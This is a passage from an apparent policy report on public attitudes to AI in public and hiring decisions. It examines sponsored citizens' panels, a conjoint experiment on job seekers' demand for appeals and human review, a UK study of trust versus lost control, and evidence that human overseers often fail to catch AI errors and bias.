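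Even a control group can't show which part of the event changed people's minds, because participants receive the briefing, question the experts and talk to each other, while the controls do none of these. If the briefing is slanted, its influence is counted as part of the "effect of deliberation". The results fit equally well whether people became more accepting because they knew more about AI or because experts on AI spent a weekend telling them about it.

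Baumann and colleagues found that acceptance of AI decisions in Switzerland fell between 2022 and 2023. People were learning about AI in those years, from the news and from trying it themselves, so learning evidently doesn't always make people more favourable. What they learn and who teaches them may matter a good deal. An organiser could test this by giving a random half of the deliberation groups a briefing by AI's critics and the other half a briefing by its developers. If both halves became more accepting, there would be a much stronger case that deliberation itself raises acceptance.

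### Who writes the briefing

The strongest criticism of sponsored exercises comes from Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all the sessions of two citizens' panels on European technology policy. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", which means making the public appear involved while leaving no real chance that its views will change anything.

In one panel, 150 citizens from across the European Union met over three weekends in early 2023 to discuss virtual worlds. The European Commission asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which excluded the question of whether to develop them at all. The organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without presenting a critical view alongside it. Participants sent questions to a committee of experts, who answered at the end of the weekend,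 after the groups had recorded their first ideas. An improvisational theatre troupe also gave comic answers to the same questions. In the last working session, one participant still had to ask what the metaverse was.

More than a quarter of that panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. One mentioned binding legislation and another penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart argue that this reflects how the organisers framed the subject.

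The other panel, on AI, brought together 60 Belgians in early 2024, after the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the union's main AI law. The organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, and the experts mostly presented AI's potential, although some warned of deepfakes. The panel's task was to produce broad "visions", which are harder to hold a government to than specific recommendations.

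Petit and Oleart document the framing in detail, but they had no similar panel with a different briefing for comparison, and some participants may already have wanted more investment in European technology. The researchers see no problem in a panel simply agreeing with existing policy, but they object that large technology companies had lobbied heavily over this policy, so the panels lent public approval to positions that industry had helped to write.

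The same concern applies to the Industry-Wide Forum, whose sponsors sell the products under discussion. Its guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants who thought companies should hold back agents altogether would have found it hard to say so in answer to either question. Such sponsorship is not unusual, since Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024).

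The organisers reply that they have outsiders check the materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, these included the Center for Democracy and Technology (a civil liberties group) and academics from two Indian institutions. Meta describes "objective, unbiased education" as a key part of its forums and develops the materials with Stanford and other outside experts. Outside review is a better safeguard than a sponsor's good intentions, but not all the reviewers were fully independent. The Collective Intelligence Project helped vet the briefing for a forum it was also advising, and some reviewers also spoke on the expert panels.

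The EPFL AI Center has a different interest because it does research on AI. One of its professors gave the main introduction, which covered Swiss AI initiatives among other topics. The assembly then proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop, among the possible recipients. This doesn't prove that the organisers steered the result, since members might have backed university research anyway. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But the assembly's recommendation to fund its host would be more convincing if someone from outside EPFL had given the introduction.

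EPFL replies that neutrality was the central principle of the whole process. On average, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and the facilitators' at 10.1. These ratings are good evidence that nobody felt pushed, but weaker evidence that the briefing was balanced, because members can't notice that an argument was left out if they have never heard it.

### Advice that sponsors can ignore

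Organisers also decide what happens to the results. Petit and Oleart report that after the panel on virtual worlds, the Commission published a policy paper that mostly used the citizens' recommendations where they supported its own arguments. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company designed its 2023 forum to "complement" input from experts and academics. EPFL calls the Swiss proposals a working basis for debate and plans to explore how they could contribute to future initiatives.

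Asked about this, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system, but that "the commitment is very real". Outsiders can check a commitment to act but not a commitment to listen, which is also easier to keep. A sponsor could make its promise testable by stating in advance which product decisions are still open, and afterwards responding to each recommendation with either a change or a reason for refusing it.

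Petit and Oleart cite the political theorist Cristina Lafont, who objects that if the recommendations were binding, everyone who did not take part would have to defer blindly to a few randomly chosen people. The 40 Swiss members were diverse, but the public did not elect them and cannot vote them out. If they could pass laws, other people would object much as they do to being governed by an AI. Lafont's argument supports letting elected bodies decide, but it doesn't justify leaving recommendations unanswered.

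### From individual decisions to collective ones

A civic assembly in Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, dealt more directly with AI in collective decisions. The county asked residents how their own local government should use AI, after a radio report that some governments in the state were using it without clear policies. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental costs of data centres and the possible benefits for county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can carry out the recommendations itself, and residents who dislike its response can vote against the officials responsible.

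How well the safeguards in the other exercises carry over to collective decisions depends on whether one person can use them without affecting everyone else. Suppose the council in the town with extra tax to spend asks an AI to draft the budget. Disclosure works as it does for a job applicant, because the council can say what the AI did. The right to correct data may work even better. If a resident shows that the flood forecast uses the wrong height for her street, the council can fix the forecast for all her neighbours too.

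An appeal is much harder to transfer to collective decisions. An employer can reconsider one rejected applicant and leave the other decisions alone, but a council can't build the library for one resident and the flood barrier for another. If a resident's appeal succeeds, the council has to reopen the whole town's budget, so the people who were happy with it need a hearing too. Colorado's right to human review protects consumers in their dealings with companies. It wasn't designed for a town budget, which isn't a decision about any one consumer.

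Approval before a final action also works differently in the town than when an agent books a flight. The person who approves the flight is the one who will travel, whereas the councillors might approve the AI's budget while the residents live with the result. Residents would have more protection if the council had to publish the options the AI rejected, since which options are left out can matter as much as the final vote.

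Independent audits and a public say over the rules are probably more useful in the town than in a job dispute. If the AI slightly favours one district every year, each resident loses only a little, so few will complain, but an auditor could add up the effect over several budgets. The residents could also set the AI's criteria beforehand, for instance whether the value of the houses behind the flood barrier should count for more than the number of people living in them.

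## Why do people want oversight and recourse even when they think AI performs well?

People want safeguards partly to catch AI's mistakes, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason. In an experiment on AI hiring, job seekers valued a right of appeal as much when the system made few errors as when it made many. In another experiment, reading about the benefits of AI made British respondents trust their government more but feel less in control of it. Both results suggest better performance alone won't end the demand for safeguards. Human oversight may not give people the protection they want, however, because the humans who check AI often miss its errors.

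### Two explanations

Oversight is the power to monitor, correct or stop an AI system, and recourse is a way for people to challenge its decisions. The simpler explanation for why people want them is that they help correct errors. In the town with extra tax to spend, a resident may want a councillor to check the AI's flood forecast because it could have the wrong height for her street. The other explanation is that people value these safeguards for their own sake. Being able to object gives the resident a voice and some control, and shows that the council takes her seriously, even if the forecast is right.

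Both ideas come from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the way others reach a decision, as well as the result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate them by looking at what happens when AI makes fewer mistakes. A simple formula shows why this is a useful test:

value of an appeal = e × r × g + s,

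where e is the chance that the system gets a case wrong, r is the chance that an appeal puts the mistake right, g is what the right result is worth to the person, and s is the value of being able to appeal at all.

If people care only about correcting errors, s is zero. Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% would then reduce the value of an appeal to a third of what it was, and a perfect system would make appeals worthless. If people care only about standing and control, the first part of the formula disappears and accuracy doesn't affect the value of an appeal. If they care about both, appeals lose some of their value as AI improves, but never all of it.

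Older experiments give some reason to think that s is above zero. Wang and colleagues cite one in which people judged a process fairer after giving their opinion, even though it was too late to change the decision. In another, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecast much. In a third, people valued being able to interpret an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy tested, but rated this as less important when the AI was more accurate.

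### The hiring experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific in June 2026. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and, from each pair, chose the one they would rather be evaluated by. The descriptions varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, an independent bias audit, or the option to be evaluated by a human from the start (an opt-out).

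A computer combined these features at random, so a system that allowed appeals was no more likely than others to have a low error rate. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen | Change in that effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides after advice from AI | +0.287 | −0.046 (both forms of human decision combined) |
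| A human decides among applicants the AI lets through | +0.257 | As above |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 |
| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 |

Respondents had to choose one system from each pair, so the average system was chosen half the time. Systems in which the AI decided alone were chosen 32.0% of the time, and those in which a human decided after AI advice were chosen 60.4% of the time. After accounting for the systems' other features, the difference is 28.7 percentage points. This effect reflects both how many people prefer a human and how strongly, so a few people with firm views can raise it as much as many with mild ones. Neither the 29 points nor the 60% is therefore the share of job seekers who want a human to decide. The preference does seem to have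 been widespread, since about 77% of respondents picked systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one, though eight choices per person give only a rough idea of any individual's views.

Appeals provide the clearest test of the two explanations, because an applicant uses one to overturn a wrongful rejection. The average effect of an appeal was 0.156. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, the effect should have been roughly 0.08 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 0.23 when it rejected 30%, an increase of about 0.16. This prediction is approximate, because people's choices don't have to change in exact proportion to the value they place on a feature, but the estimated increase was far smaller, at 0.001, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.022. Even the top of that range is only about a seventh of the predicted increase.

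Because failing to find a change doesn't show that there was none, Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat a change as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 0.05 of zero. The changes for appeals, opt-outs and audits were all negligible by this standard, as was the change for explanations in a separate analysis.

The effect of human involvement didn't grow as the error rate rose, though it should have if people wanted humans to correct errors. It was 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. However, there is no clear change under a different statistical model, so the experiment doesn't show that people lose interest in human decisions as errors increase.

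Respondents also slightly preferred a human who decides after AI advice to one who sees only the applicants the AI lets through. This preference hardly changed as wrongful rejections became more common, even though only the first human can accept someone the AI would reject.

### Other ways to read the result

The experiment rules out the simplest version of the error-correction explanation, but a more complicated version could still be right. Respondents knew that an appeal was available but not how well it worked. They may have assumed that a company with a poor hiring system also runs poor appeals. Suppose they expected appeals to correct 60% of mistakes when the error rate was 10%, but only 20% when it was 30%. Appeals would then rescue 6% of qualified applicants in both cases, so even someone who valued them only for correcting mistakes would value them equally.

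They may also have doubted the error rates. A real employer has an interest in making its system sound accurate, and applicants can't easily check. An appeal protects applicants if a claimed error rate of 10% is really 25%, so it is worth having even when the claimed rate is low.

Another possibility is that people comparing two columns of features didn't work out how the features combined. They may have given separate credit for the appeal and the low error rate, then added the two. They did pay attention to the error rate, since it strongly affected their choices and 92% correctly recalled that it varied. But noticing the error rate is easier than reasoning about how it changes the value of an appeal.

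The error rate also never fell below 10%, which still means one in ten qualified applicants loses out. A study with error rates of 1% or 0.1% would better test whether people want safeguards even when AI performs well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are consistent with a concern for dignity or standing, but also with a general distrust of unaccountable systems.

### From job applications to public decisions

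The experiment covered decisions companies make about individuals, so its ranking of safeguards may not apply to decisions that bind everyone. A job seeker who dislikes one employer's system can apply elsewhere, but a resident can't opt out of her town's budget. Audits came last in the experiment, perhaps because one applicant gains little from a check on how a system treats whole groups. Audits are probably more useful for a town budget, and individual appeals less so, as the discussion of what panels ask for showed.

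Standing may matter more in public decisions than in hiring, because the council governs in the residents' name, while applicants have no claim to run the company they want to work for. But a budget isn't about one person the way a rejection letter is, so residents may feel less personally slighted by a decision they had no part in.

Errors are also harder to define in politics. Wang and colleagues could state how many qualified applicants a system rejected, but there is no agreed rate at which budgets fund the wrong project. If residents disagree about whether the library was a mistake, a safeguard determines who gets to reconsider the choice rather than simply correcting it. This gives people a reason to want oversight of political decisions regardless of the AI's accuracy.

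The experiment also made every safeguard free. A real appeal takes time and money, and someone who wants one in principle may not want to pay a higher tax for it. And respondents had no option to reject both systems. Outside the paired choices, they were slightly more willing to apply to employers that use AI hiring (an average of 3.24 out of 5) than to agree that such employers have the right to decide this way (2.85). People may go along with a system without accepting its authority, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that the losers consent, as a democracy needs them to.

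### More trust, less control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a UK experiment by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, is closer to political decisions because it concerns public authorities. It starts from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party hands a task to another that it can't fully monitor. The researchers expected people to worry about AI in government if they couldn't understand its decisions, return to human administration, or challenge the results.

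For each of the three cases (tax, welfare and bail), participants read one of five versions, chosen at random. One described the work as humans do it now. Another described AI doing routine parts of the work faster, more consistently or more cheaply. The other three repeated these benefits and added a warning that either nobody understood the AI's criteria, the state had become dependent on it, or people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions.

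After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control on scales from 1 to 7. One statement about loss of control said that "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected the participant's life.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
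| Benefits and a warning about dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and a warning that decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and a warning about opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The first two rows show that trust in government and people's sense of control can move in opposite directions. The description of human work focused on delays and careless or inconsistent decisions, while the description of AI was entirely positive. Participants therefore trusted the government half a point more under AI, even though their sense of lost control also rose by about a third of a point. This increase is modest, but if people felt in control whenever government worked well, we would expect a decrease.

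The warnings had much larger effects. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read one wanted less AI in government, while 45% of those who read about human work wanted more AI than the state uses now.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using AI, because the description of human work lacked the defects in the AI warnings. The human officials were slow and made mistakes, but they didn't use secret criteria or leave citizens without a practical way to object. The increase in lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4 therefore reflects both the change from humans to AI and the change from an ordinary administration to a badly run one. About 70% of the increase remains when the warnings are compared with the favourable description of AI, so most of the effect comes from the defects that the warnings describe.

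Citizens might feel just as powerless in a human tax office that kept its rules secret and ignored objections. Testing this would have required a sixth version describing such an office. A seventh could have described AI that people understand, can challenge and can replace. If the sense of lost control had returned to 4.14 in the seventh version, good safeguards would seem to be enough, whereas a score near 4.50 would suggest that people object to something about AI that safeguards don't fix.

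The warnings also mentioned mistakes. In one description, the tax authority's AI system made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and nobody left on the staff had the expertise to find the cause. Participants could have reacted to the errors, the loss of control or both, and the experiment can't show which. Strong language, such as the claim that the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system", may also have inflated the 66% to 71%.

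Even the participants who read about human work averaged 4.14 on the control scale, slightly toward feeling that they had lost control. Human government evidently doesn't guarantee that people feel in charge. Those who resist AI may be trying to avoid losing more of their already limited influence.

Wuttke and his co-authors warn of "failure by success", in which people first support AI because it makes government more efficient, then withdraw that support as they notice how dependent and powerless they have become. Their experiment makes this plausible, but it measured reactions within a few minutes. People might instead grow used to AI in public offices, as they have to other technology, and worry about it less.

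### Those affected should decide

In the Collective Intelligence Project's Round 9, at least 45% of every group endorsed the argument that the decision is ours because "we humans are the ones affected", whereas the AI "is not affected at all". This argument would be just as strong if the AI never made a mistake, which may help explain why most participants also ruled out AI making certain decisions even if it is more accurate.

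However, people can agree with a sentence without it being their main reason, and they can interpret it differently. It may be about incentives, since an AI that loses nothing when the basement floods may have too little reason to prevent the flood. This is still a worry about bad decisions, and evidence of good ones could answer it. Or the sentence may be about entitlement, meaning that the people who will live with the flood barrier have a right to choose it, however good the AI's judgment is.

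The argument also fits some decisions better than others. In a criminal trial, having no personal stake in the sentence is normally a reason to trust a judge. A town's budget is different because residents are choosing how to use their own money. The Round 9 statement is therefore a better reason to keep AI from making everyone's rules than to keep it out of the courtroom, where participants opposed it at least as firmly.

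Political values seem to matter too. According to *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, Germans with a more liberal idea of democracy tend to support AI less in high-level politics, but not in lower-level decisions. Worry about mistakes alone would not obviously explain that difference. This is a correlation in one country, so something else about these respondents could explain it.

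### Equal control and someone who answers

Political philosophers have developed the idea of entitlement further. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) ask why AI shouldn't replace voting if it could capture people's wishes in more detail than a ballot. Counting votes is crude, and different methods can produce different winners from the same ballots.

One answer is that democratic authority requires equal control. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that citizens should share equally in controlling the state. Voting makes this equality visible, because everyone knows that each person has one vote. If a council instead of holding a vote asked an AI to read a thousand letters from residents and choose the project they want most, the AI might give more weight to a fluent letter than to a clumsy one, and the residents would have no reliable way to tell. They couldn't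 give informed consent to a procedure they didn't understand.

Someone must also answer for the decision. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, but doing so doesn't commit it to a choice. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that politicians also invent reasons after the fact, but argue that people can hold an official responsible. A councillor who defends the library has to answer for that position at the next meeting and the next election. Nobody can punish a language model in a way that matters to it, and it may defend the flood barrier just as readily if someone asks it to.

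Better performance doesn't remove this problem and could make it worse. Revel and Pénigaud say that people should be able to withdraw the authority they give. If everyone believes that an AI is far wiser than they are, nobody will feel qualified to overrule it, and residents' formal power to do so will be useless in practice. By contrast, the error-correction explanation implies that a wiser AI needs less supervision.

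These arguments don't rule out every use of AI in government. A town could publish the exact rule by which its AI weighs residents' letters, which would partly meet the first objection. The councillors who adopt its budget could accept full responsibility and lose their seats over it. Democracies already give considerable authority to courts and central banks, which voters don't control directly, but these bodies usually publish their reasons and work under laws that elected politicians can change. A town might give an AI a narrow task on similar terms. Revel and Pénigaud themselves favour AI that helps people discover what they have in common, as long as its conclusions don't bind anyone.

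The argument from equal control is about what makes authority legitimate, so polls can't prove or refute it. But it shows that wanting a human in charge of a very accurate AI is coherent and needn't come from ignorance about how well AI works.

### Does human oversight catch mistakes?

People may ask for human oversight because it comforts them, whether or not it protects them. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Langer, Baum and Laux, describes strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces AI's risks. A person who merely approves what the AI proposes could make a bad system look trustworthy.

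The article gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who get 80% right. If the diagnosis is a yes or no and the AI and a doctor make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 26 of every 100 patients. The AI will be right about roughly 18 of those and the doctor about 8. A doctor who always insists on her own judgment therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. She improves it only if she overrules the AI correctly more often than wrongly, which gets harder as the AI improves because there are fewer mistakes to find.

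*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether professionals stop AI from discriminating. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend money to. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

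The professionals followed the generic AI's advice as often as the fair AI's, so their oversight didn't stop the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants sometimes overruled it to suit their own preferences. Human oversight can therefore fail by letting an AI's bias through or by adding the overseer's own.

Money may explain part of this. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the generic AI's predictions were about 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair AI's. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The experiment's results may therefore reflect people's unwillingness to give up earnings to prevent discrimination more than an inability to notice it. Overseers in real companies have similar incentives.

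The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. In the town, correcting the AI's budget would take a lot of work, because a councillor who adds money for the roads has to take it from something else. And if residents elect councillors who share their trust in AI, those councillors may be worse at finding its mistakes.

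Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, isn't inevitable. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI that explains its output, nine studies found the bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had nothing at stake and knew little about the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Gaudeul and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their participants were also professionals, though they were choosing among strangers in an online game and would never work with the people they hired.

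### Reassurance or protection?

These failures show that people may not get the protection they ask for, but not that they want only reassurance. In the UK experiment, the warning about challenging tax decisions explained that a human officially had to sign every assessment but had become "a mere rubber stamp". The welfare version described a human supervisor who approved decisions without properly reviewing them. Participants who read these warnings felt much less in control than those who read only about AI's benefits. The warnings also described discouraging appeals procedures, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the lack of real review. Still, human approval did little to reassure participants who knew it was a formality.

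People usually don't know whether the human involved has the time or authority to disagree with the AI. Job seekers in the hiring experiment saw that a human would decide, but weren't told this. Adding a human affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An employer could therefore gain about as much approval by adding a human who changes nothing as by sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection.

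An appeal may protect people better than routine approval. Someone who reviews hundreds of mostly correct decisions has little reason to suspect any one of them, whereas an appeal draws attention to a particular case and often supplies a fact that the AI didn't have and the reviewer can check, such as the height of a resident's street. But the reviewer may still defer to the AI, and none of these experiments compared appeals with routine approval.

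*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for real human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human's reasons. If councillors decide that protecting homes matters more than protecting property values, the AI's budget should change accordingly. Tracing means that responsibility leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A council officer whose name is on the budget, but who can neither explain nor alter it, doesn't meet this condition. This arrangement wouldn't satisfy Revel and Pénigaud either, because residents could blame the officer for a decision the officer couldn't have changed. Oversight in name only therefore fails both people who want accountability and people who want fewer mistakes.

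Several measures could make oversight more effective. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of that research, also recommends continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It adds that companies need to design fairer systems, since individual overseers can't be expected to make up for bad ones.

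The town could test its safeguards. Before the councillors review the AI's draft budget, an auditor could insert a few mistakes, such as the wrong height for a street or a repair bill counted twice, and record how many the councillors find. If they find hardly any, the council would need to give them more time, better information or expert help before asking residents to rely on their approval.
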